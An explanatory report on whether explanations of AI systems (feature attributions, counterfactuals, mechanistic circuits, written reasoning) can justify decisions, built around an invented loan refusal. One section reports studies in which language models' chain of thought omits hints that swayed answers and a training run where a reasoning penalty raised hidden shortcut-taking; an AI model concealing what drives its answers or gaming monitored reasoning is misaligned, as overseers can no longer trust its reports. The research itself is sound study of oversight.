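# Whether explaining an AI system can ground justified decisions and accountability

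## What explanation, justification and accountability mean for an AI system

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In the 1980s, researchers were already working on explanations for expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the abbreviation XAI to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for proposals for systems that people could understand and trust. Many systems now learn from data rather than relying on hand-written rules, and even their builders often cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Banks use them to judge loan applications, hospitals to sort patients and governments to allocate welfare, and lawmakers have responded by requiring explanations.

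People who ask for an explanation usually want it for a further purpose. A bank manager wants to know whether to act on a model's estimate, and the customer wants to know whether to accept the result. The practical question is what people are entitled to do with an output if they know how the system reached it.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation here is an account of how or why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and also the research that aims at this understanding. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. He treats explanation as one way to understand the cause of a decision. Another way is to build a system whose decisions are easy to understand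 in the first place.

Miller distinguishes justification from both. Justifying a decision means showing why it is good, which doesn't require describing how it was made. If a clerk refuses a loan on a coin toss and the applicant later turns out to have concealed large debts, the coin toss explains the refusal, but the debts may justify it even though they played no part in it. Conversely, a lender could explain completely and accurately how its model marked an applicant down for her surname, and the explanation would not justify the lower score.

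Lawyers know the same distinction from their own work. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) describes it using the philosophical terms "context of discovery" (how a decision was reached) and "context of justification" (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the judge's neural activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. Górski objects that technical explanations often give credit applicants the equivalent of a record of neural activity.

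Some writers use "explanation" broadly enough to include justification. Górski wants courts to read the legal term this way. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines explaining an act as giving an audience information from which it can reach a justified understanding of the act, and this information may include the agent's justifying reasons. Official guidance can be even broader. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, describe guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute that lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A "fairness explanation" covers the steps an organisation took to keep its decisions unbiased, which is already part of a case for the decisions.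 The narrow sense is more useful here because it keeps explanation separate from justification, so that we can ask whether one supports the other.

In this report, "justification" means reasons that show a decision to be right or permissible, whatever process produced it. Tajouri and colleagues instead define justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable to the people it affects. They are right that reasons are offered to somebody, and reasons that mean nothing to that person partly fail. But people accept bad reasons and reject good ones. How far a true explanation helps to justify a decision is disputed. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain.

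### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is the standing of an authority, or of its procedure, to make decisions that bind others. Someone who lacks that standing can still make the right decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out two senses of the word, used by philosophers and sociologists. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is in fact justifiable. Normative legitimacy also differs from justice. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate yet unjust, and Philip Pettit adds that a state can impose a just order improperly and so lack legitimacy.

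Writers on automated decisions often overlook these distinctions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises theorists who confuse the legitimacy of such systems with public acceptance, or with other values such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Even if a welfare office proves that its model is more accurate than its staff, it still has to show that letting a model make decisions about benefits is legitimate.

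Lazar describes power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Those who hold it govern when they settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They can do this only if the powerful can explain their decision-making, so Lazar treats explanation as necessary for legitimacy. He holds that the powerful owe it to the whole political community, including people whose own applications succeeded.

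Accountability adds a relationship between an actor and a forum. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes an actor, either a person or an organisation, who must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and its verdict may have consequences for the actor. In practice, the explaining, questioning and judging tend to happen in that order. Mark Bovens, a political scientist, was writing about European institutions and not about AI, but his definition has proved useful in other fields.

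Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences for the actor. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists on possible consequences, because without them the actor is merely providing information and commits itself to nothing. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would leave out ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone formally but may still be very effective at securing redress. It would also suggest that forums only look for fault, when they often approve of what an actor did and sometimes reward it. Consequences need not follow in every case, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

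On this definition, a lender that publishes a full description of its model is transparent but not accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the description. A letter telling the applicant the reasons for a refusal comes closer, but if she cannot question it before anyone with the power to respond, most of the accountability relationship is still missing. In both cases the lender is the actor that owes an account, and the model's output and any explanation of it are material for that account.

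Williams and colleagues put these ideas in sequence. Transparency makes information available, interpretability makes it understandable, and explainability requires the operator to select from it and convey it to a specific audience. Accountability comes last, but it also motivates the earlier steps, since an operator who answers to nobody for being opaque has little reason to change. They recommend asking of any arrangement who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism, and saying that the algorithm is explainable answers none of these questions.

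### Three decisions that need different justifications

Justifying "the use of AI" can mean justifying different decisions, such as a lender's decision to adopt a model, a loan officer's decision to refuse an applicant or a developer's decision to release a model to the public. Each decision-maker needs different reasons and has to convince different people.

Adopting a system is a decision about everyone it will assess. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve the word "justification" for this case and divide it into an epistemic and a moral part. The epistemic part is reliability. Developers measure how often the model errs on data held back from training, and infer how often it will err in use. The inference is sound if the test set is large enough and future cases resemble those in the data. Nobody has to know how the model works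 inside to make this inference, but it fails if the population changes or if the model has picked up on some accident of the data. The moral part includes fairness, privacy and whether the model predicts the right thing. Huang and Grote note that health costs, which are easy to measure, may be a poor stand-in for how much care patients need.

The developers and the institution that wants to use the model bear the burden of proof for adopting it. They have to convince the lender's risk managers, auditors and supervisory authorities, who have the expertise to check the claim. Applicants cannot be expected to evaluate error rates themselves. Huang and Grote compare applicants to laypeople who trust science, and say that applicants are entitled to assurance that competent people have done the checking.

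A model that is right about nine applicants in ten may still be wrong about a particular applicant, perhaps because someone typed a wrong figure into her file. The decision-maker needs reasons that apply to her, and has to satisfy her and anyone who reviews the decision on her behalf. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may follow the expert, and nearly always does, but cannot give the expert's conclusion as the whole reason for the judgment. The burden of proof also tends to shift to the applicant. Huang and Grote observe that an applicant who wants to contest a refusal has to find the error herself.

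Reasons for one of these decisions do not justify the other. A good track record does not show that the lender treated this applicant correctly. A sensible explanation of her case does not justify the model either, because, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, an explanation of a single decision covers only a small segment of the model and is no evidence that the whole is acceptable.

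Releasing a model to the public is harder to assess because the developer does not know who will use it or for what, so there is no single population to test on or kind of output to check. Many of the people at risk will never have applied for anything or agreed to any terms. Lazar uses GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of how much there is to explain. OpenAI published a technical report of about 100 pages and a 60-page "system card" on risks and mitigations, but kept the training data and the model's size secret. Any particular effect of GPT-4 might come from its training data, one of several rounds of training, or the filters and other software around it.

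The people to convince first are those inside the company who can stop the release, and then any regulator with a say in it. If Lazar is right about publicity, the public is also owed a justification wherever the released system comes to govern what people may say or see. All of them need evidence of what the model can do, and would do, across uses that nobody has listed, and an explanation of why it gave one particular answer is a small part of that evidence.

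### A loan case and five kinds of explanation

An invented case will serve for the comparisons that follow. A woman applies for a loan. She already owes 9,000 euros. The lender's model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.56, and the lender requires more than 0.60, so it refuses her. The average estimate over all applicants is 0.66. Her debt contributes −0.09 to her own estimate, her income −0.04 and her credit history +0.03:

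0.66 − 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.56

Had she owed 7,500 euros, with everything else the same, the estimate would have been 0.61 and she would have received the loan.

The sum is a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of the output. How software computes the shares and whether they are true of the model are separate problems. The sentence about 7,500 euros is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Both are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, produces them after the output.

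The lender could instead have used a model simple enough to read, such as a short formula with a fixed weight for each input. Tajouri and colleagues note that explanations from such models typically represent the decision process more accurately than post-hoc explanations do. But Górski points out that even logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities, takes some expertise to follow.

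If the model were a neural network, researchers could also attempt a mechanistic explanation, which identifies the internal features and computations that cause the output. They might look for a part of the network that responds to debt, alter it, and see whether the estimate changes. If the lender had given the application to a language model, it could ask the model for reasons and receive the model's own account, a fluent paragraph about debt and income. Explanations of every kind can differ in faithfulness, the extent to which they match what actually produced the output, and a fluent paragraph can be unfaithful.

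The explanations also answer slightly different questions. Miller found wide agreement in the literature that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. The attribution compares the applicant with the average and shows that she is 0.10 below it, mostly because of her debt. The counterfactual compares her refusal with an approval. If she wants to know why she was refused when a colleague with the same salary got a loan last month, neither explanation answers her question.

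Even if every number in the case is correct and both explanations are faithful, questions remain about the refusal. If the model's estimates are accurate on average, about 56 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay, so by refusing them the lender turns away more people who would repay than people who would not. Why is the approval threshold, which does not come from the model, set at 0.60? Is the debt in her file hers? Does it matter if she borrowed to pay for medical treatment? Would another model, equally accurate overall, have approved her? If she pays off 1,500 euros, does the lender owe her the loan? If the refusal was a mistake, who has to answer for it, and to whom?

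## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

Both explanations of the loan refusal point to the applicant's debt. Suppose the model actually marked her down for her postcode, and the software that produced the explanations missed this. She pays off 1,500 euros, applies again and is refused again. The loan officer approved heavy debt as a sensible reason for caution, but it played no part in the model's estimate. An auditor looking for discrimination finds nothing to follow up, although the model used her postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity.

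The refusal could still be correct, but something other than the explanation would make it so, and the lender would have just as much support for its decision without the explanation. The same is true of other uses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who relies on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons and a developer who corrects a fault the model doesn't have.

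A faithful explanation is easy to confuse with a plausible one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. Their explanation of one result gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation was ridiculous but useful, because the program really did depend on such words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. Comparing the explanation with expert opinion would therefore have tested the program, but could not have shown whether the explanation was true.

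Many people who use these methods run no better test. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 44.1% evaluated their explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, and 23.5% either did not check faithfulness or assumed it.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

Ribeiro and his co-authors produced their explanation with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. For the loan, the software would vary the applicant's debt, income and history and look for a short weighted sum that gives roughly the model's estimates for people like her. Formally, the explanation of case x is

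ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, G is a family of simple formulas, L measures how badly a formula g matches the model near x, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. In the usual version,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a simplified description of it and D is a measure of distance.

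The analyst has to choose nearly everything in these formulas except f and x. The width σ sets which people count as similar to the applicant, and *s-LIME* (2022) examines how this choice affects both the fit of the formula and the meaning of its weights. The analyst also chooses the distance measure, the number of inputs to report and the simplified description. A bad description can rule out a true explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of important patches in the image will explain the label. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model is highly nonlinear close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They recommend measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

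Another weakness of giving each input a single weight is that one number may not express how much the input matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of an insect that you think is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings wouldn't change your mind, since bees lose wings, but learning that it has two might convince you that it is a fly.

SHAP, the best-known alternative, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Each input receives the average change it makes to the estimate as the inputs become known one by one, over every possible order:

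φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, M is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the estimate when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The attribution in the loan case is a set of Shapley values. With neither debt nor income known, the estimate is 0.66. It is 0.58 with debt alone, 0.63 with income alone and 0.53 with both. Credit history adds 0.03 no matter when it is included, so only the order of debt and income matters.

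| Order | Change from debt | Change from income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.58 − 0.66 = −0.08 | 0.53 − 0.58 = −0.05 |
| Income, then debt | 0.53 − 0.63 = −0.10 | 0.63 − 0.66 = −0.03 |
| Average | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Debt alone would lower the estimate by 0.08 and income alone by 0.03, a total of 0.11. Together they lower it by 0.13, because in this model a large debt lowers the estimate more for someone with a low income. The Shapley formula splits the extra 0.02 evenly between them, but this split is a convention for dividing a joint effect and doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

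Lundberg and Lee defend the convention by proving that only the Shapley values meet three requirements: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. But the proof takes v as given, and the analyst has to supply it. Most models cannot produce an estimate from debt alone, so the software fills in the unknown inputs many times and averages the results. It can take incomes from applicants with similar debts, as Lundberg and Lee's definition requires, or from all applicants, which is easier to compute but may combine debts and incomes that no real applicant has. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that neither choice is correct in general, because drawing from all applicants suits questions about the model, while drawing from similar applicants suits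 questions about the wider system, where impossible combinations would mislead.

Even the way a lender records an input can change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a made-up lending example in which Ann is 30, unusually young for the data. If the analyst records her age as "under 50", which is typical, age becomes less important in her explanation, although the classifier is the same.

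### The comparison group

The attribution compares the applicant's estimate with the average estimate of 0.66. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average may not be what anyone expected, and that there may be no possible case that would receive it.

Suppose the lender instead compares her with people it narrowly approved. Their average estimate is 0.62, and they owe almost as much as she does but earn more. The Shapley values might then be as follows.

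| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with narrow approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Debt | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Income | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Credit history | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Her estimate | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Her main problem is now her income, although the model and her file are the same and both columns are true. *Do not explain without context* (2021) shows this effect on a real model by explaining one credit applicant's result in comparison with all applicants, with those who defaulted and with those who repaid. An explanation that omits its comparison group is therefore incomplete and can mislead, because readers will supply a comparison of their own.

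Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason given for a refusal. They trained a model on simulated credit records, for which they knew the true formula for the risk of default. They compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passes whose records the model treated as most similar. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the comparison group but replacing the trained model with the true formula changed it for about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group therefore affected the stated reason more than the model's errors did.

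One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. People in the broad sample also used 53% on average, so compared with them, the overdue account was the leading reason. The more similar applicants all had overdue accounts too but used only 27% of their credit, so compared with them, the applicant's higher credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

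Shanklin and colleagues argue that what an explanation is used for can settle some of these choices. A refusal notice should explain why people failed rather than passed, so it should compare them with applicants close to the approval threshold. How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley sharing splits the 4 points equally between the two joint factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The notice can therefore fail the applicant even when the Shapley values are calculated correctly. If the figure for credit use was a clerical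 error, for example, she would have no reason to check it.

### When several explanations fit

People who apply more than one explanation method to the same output often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another indicated that it had counted against it.

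Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including German credit records and data from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a model that classified news articles, where each word is an input. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches instead of single pixels. When the researchers asked users which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of the answers users either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

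LIME estimates the slope of the model around a case, and SHAP divides among the inputs the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Both can be accurate and still rank the inputs differently, so conflicting answers don't prove that any of the methods is wrong. But a lender with several methods can choose the explanation it prefers, and the applicant sees only that one.

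Mechanistic explanations may also have this problem, even though researchers look inside the network for the computation itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's standards lead to a single answer. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, a logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part that connects inputs to an output. They kept the circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly with everything else removed, then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps.

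They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that, when altered, had the same effect as altering the matching step of the algorithm. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different placements. Most of these explanations are incompatible, since they describe different steps or put the same steps in different places. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

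These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size. They take seriously the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. I would accept that reply for an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour, but it is less help to a lender who wants to show that its model ignores ethnicity. A circuit that reproduces the estimates without using postcode shows that the model could have worked that way, but the rest of the network may also have contributed to the estimates.

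Several models can also fit the same data, which is a separate source of variation. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. Their SHAP values differed, and some models reversed the order of the two least important inputs. Each set of values may be true of its own model. The mistake would be to read one as a fact about creditworthiness. (Equally accurate models can also disagree about whom to refuse, which becomes important when an applicant contests a decision.)

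### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its readers usually cannot tell where. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues build the same reasoning into their definitions, under which the explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

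That conclusion is too strong, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. The lender can check the sentence about 7,500 euros by running the model with that figure. If the estimate is 0.61, the sentence is true, however little it covers. Rudin's argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which use a simple formula to stand in for the model. Still, a reader of true but partial statements cannot know what they leave out. If the lender's model were itself a short formula with a weight for postcode, anyone reading the formula would see that weight.

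Some readable models predict about as well as opaque ones, which counters the usual objection that they are less accurate. In Rudin's best-known example, a model of three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS did. Li notes that logistic regression and decision trees remain competitive in credit scoring and that lenders use them widely. This evidence comes from records with a modest number of meaningful columns, and for such data a lender that wants an opaque model should have to show what it gains. Krishna and colleagues observe, however, that deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler models, which is why people developed post-hoc methods to explain them.

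Li also rejects the trade-off, but for a different reason. In his system, language models write explanations of patterns in the data, use them to make predictions, and revise them when the predictions are wrong. The system beat standard methods at predicting customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a video platform. But Li uses "faithful" to mean true to the patterns in the data. Predicting better with these explanations does not make the language model itself readable, and an explanation may not fully explain how the model reached its prediction.

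Rudin's advice is of little use to people who already depend on language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a readable language model.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is a better candidate for an explanation than a paragraph written afterwards, because it is part of the input from which the model produces its answer and so can affect that answer. But it may omit other things that affected the answer.

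Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They then took the cases in which adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

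*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and reported much better figures. It tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each, which suggests that it was justifying an inclination to say yes. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same model looks nearly perfect in this study and poor in the other because the two measured different failures. A model that rarely contradicts itself may still omit what influenced its answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are no guide to current ones.

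Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone who monitored only the text. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

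Written reasoning is therefore more useful when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. If a language model assessing the loan writes that the applicant's surname counts against her, the lender has a serious problem to investigate. If the reasoning mentions only debt and income, the lender has learned little about whether the surname affected the assessment. To find out, the lender should change only the surname and rerun the application several times, since language models can give different answers to the same text.

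### Testing an explanation before relying on it

Changing an input and rerunning the system is also the most direct test of other kinds of explanation. If debt mattered as much as the attribution indicates, changing the debt should change the estimate. But the altered case has to be possible. Sudjianto and Burakov always change an applicant's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used together, because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit.

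There are two ways to run this test, and they can give opposite results. Comprehensiveness removes the inputs that the explanation picked out and measures how far the score falls. Sufficiency keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains. Suppose a lender applies a fixed penalty if an applicant has either a recent default or an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant with both gets an explanation that mentions only the default. Removing the default changes nothing, because the tax bill still triggers the penalty, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the default preserves the whole penalty, so the explanation passes on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the measures test different claims, and an auditor has to decide which claim the explanation is meant to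 support. An auditor could reasonably want to know whether the applicant would have avoided the penalty without the default, or whether the default was enough to trigger it, and in this example only the second is true.

An explanation should also be stable when nothing relevant has changed. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so the analyst can run it again and see whether the same inputs rank highest. Retraining the model is a stricter test, since the retrained model may really work differently. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models trained on Taiwanese credit card data and found that the strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks, while those in between moved considerably. If a refusal notice lists one of these middle variables, it may be there only because of chance in the training run. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because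 a method can make the same mistake every time.

Agreement between explanation methods is useful evidence if the methods could easily have disagreed. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence because Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME computes Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. Developers can also create agreement through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. Huang and Hooker warn that a model's explanations can be made to look acceptable while its decisions stay largely the same. An auditor should therefore choose the methods and test cases herself. When methods disagree, she should check whether they use the same comparison group before concluding that one is wrong.

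The most demanding test is to predict cases that played no part in producing the explanation. The infidelity measure does this for attributions by comparing the changes they predict with the actual changes in the model's output. In the loan case, the attribution predicts that withholding the applicant's debt would raise her estimate by 0.09, and the actual rise is 0.10. For income, the predicted rise is 0.04 and the actual rise is 0.05. For both together, the predicted and actual rises are 0.13. These errors are small, but withholding either one alone would have lifted her estimate above 0.60, and a reader would not guess that from income's share of −0.04.

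People can take the same test. An auditor gives loan officers the explanation and some new applications, asks them to predict what the model will do, and compares their predictions with its estimates. If they do no better than colleagues who never saw the explanation, they have learned nothing reliable about the model from it. Some of the new applications should differ from the original, because Mittelstadt and colleagues insist that users of an approximation must know which cases it is reliable for. An explanation that predicts well for applicants who owe between 5,000 and 15,000 euros gives the lender no basis for explaining why someone with no debt was refused.

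## Getting from a true explanation to a justified decision

Suppose the attribution in the loan case has passed every test. It is stable, it predicts how the model treats new applications, and the debt in the applicant's file did lower her estimate by 0.09. The lender refused her because her estimate of 0.56 was below the 0.60 cutoff. At least three accounts fit these facts.

She may owe the 9,000 euros, and the lender may have a good reason for applying the same limit to everyone. Or the debt may belong to another customer with the same name, and she may owe 2,000 euros, in which case the model would have estimated 0.67 from the correct figure. Or the debt may be hers, but the lender may require an estimate above 0.60 for women and only above 0.55 for men, so a man with an identical file would have received the loan.

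The attribution is the same each time because it covers only the step from the file to the estimate. The error in the file comes before that step, and the unequal limits come after it.

| Refusal | What else is true | Premise that settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The file is accurate and everyone faces the same limit | A lender may refuse anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.60 or lower |
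| Mistaken | The 9,000 euros is another person's debt | A lender may not refuse someone because of another person's debt |
| Unlawful | Men need only more than 0.55 | A lender may not set a higher limit for women than for men |

A refusal can be mistaken even if the file is accurate. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes decisions that get the person wrong, as when a college punishes a student who did not cheat, from decisions that misjudge what the person's recorded features warrant. The lender estimated this applicant's chance of repaying at 0.56. If 70 of every 100 people with her record repay, the lender misjudged her record. If 56 of every 100 repay, the estimate is right, but she may still be one of the 56. Nobody will find out whether she would have repaid, because she never got the loan. Here too, the attribution is the same whether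 or not the refusal was mistaken.

### What a norm adds

Every premise in the table's last column is a norm, a statement of what a lender may or may not do. Joined to a norm and the relevant facts, an explanation can yield a verdict:

1. The model lowered her estimate below the limit because her file recorded a debt of 9,000 euros.
2. The debt is not hers.
3. A lender may not refuse someone because of another person's debt.
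4. So the lender was wrong to refuse her.

The explanation supplies only the first line of the argument, but that line is necessary because the error in the file would have been harmless if the model had ignored the debt. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) calls accounts of this kind normative explanations, which explain why an act is wrong, permissible or required.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) observes that people who ask why a system decided against them often suspect it used the wrong criteria. They are asking for reasons as well as causes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes explaining which inputs influenced a result from explaining why the standards are just, and warns that neither explanation provides the other.

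Explaining a decision is never enough to justify it, whether a person or an AI system made it. A complete account of why a loan officer refused someone doesn't show that he was right to. In that sense, the explanation only lacks a premise, which somebody can look for and defend. But several writers think no added premise would let an explanation of an AI system justify a decision.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

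Babic and colleagues base their argument on two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it, which is easier than going to his doctor. His wish to find out explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

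Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An effective explanation of a decision gives the motivating reasons for it.
2. Post-hoc methods cannot give motivating reasons for the output of an opaque model.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons.
4. So an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a justified decision, and people affected by a decision should have a right to a justification instead.

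To show that understanding a system is not enough to justify its decisions, they imagine a simple rule for allocating donated organs. It weighs accepted factors properly, but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone can read the rule, and reading it will make them trust it less. They also describe a model that predicts when patients will die. A hospital could explain to a patient exactly how the model reached its prediction and still not know whether it should have told him the prediction. Both examples succeed in showing that an explanation can lack a premise needed to justify a decision. For the organ rule, that premise would be a defence of the sports car penalty, which nobody can give.

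The claim that explanation is unnecessary is harder to defend. Babic and colleagues describe a queue for kidneys with 50 White patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. An algorithm puts every White patient ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. They would judge whether his place is justified by considering how much he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it, along with principles such as that race should never be a factor in the decision. Tom's prospects can be compared with those of the patients ahead of him without knowing how the model works.

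But whether race entered into the decision is a fact about how the algorithm works. The order of the queue is strong evidence that it did, though age or health could have produced the same order. Babic and colleagues also allow that Tom's place might be justifiable if a fair lottery had produced it. A lottery would put these 50 White patients in the first 50 places about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should believe that one did. Still, if a lottery would affect whether Tom has a complaint, then whether he has one depends partly on how the queue was produced.

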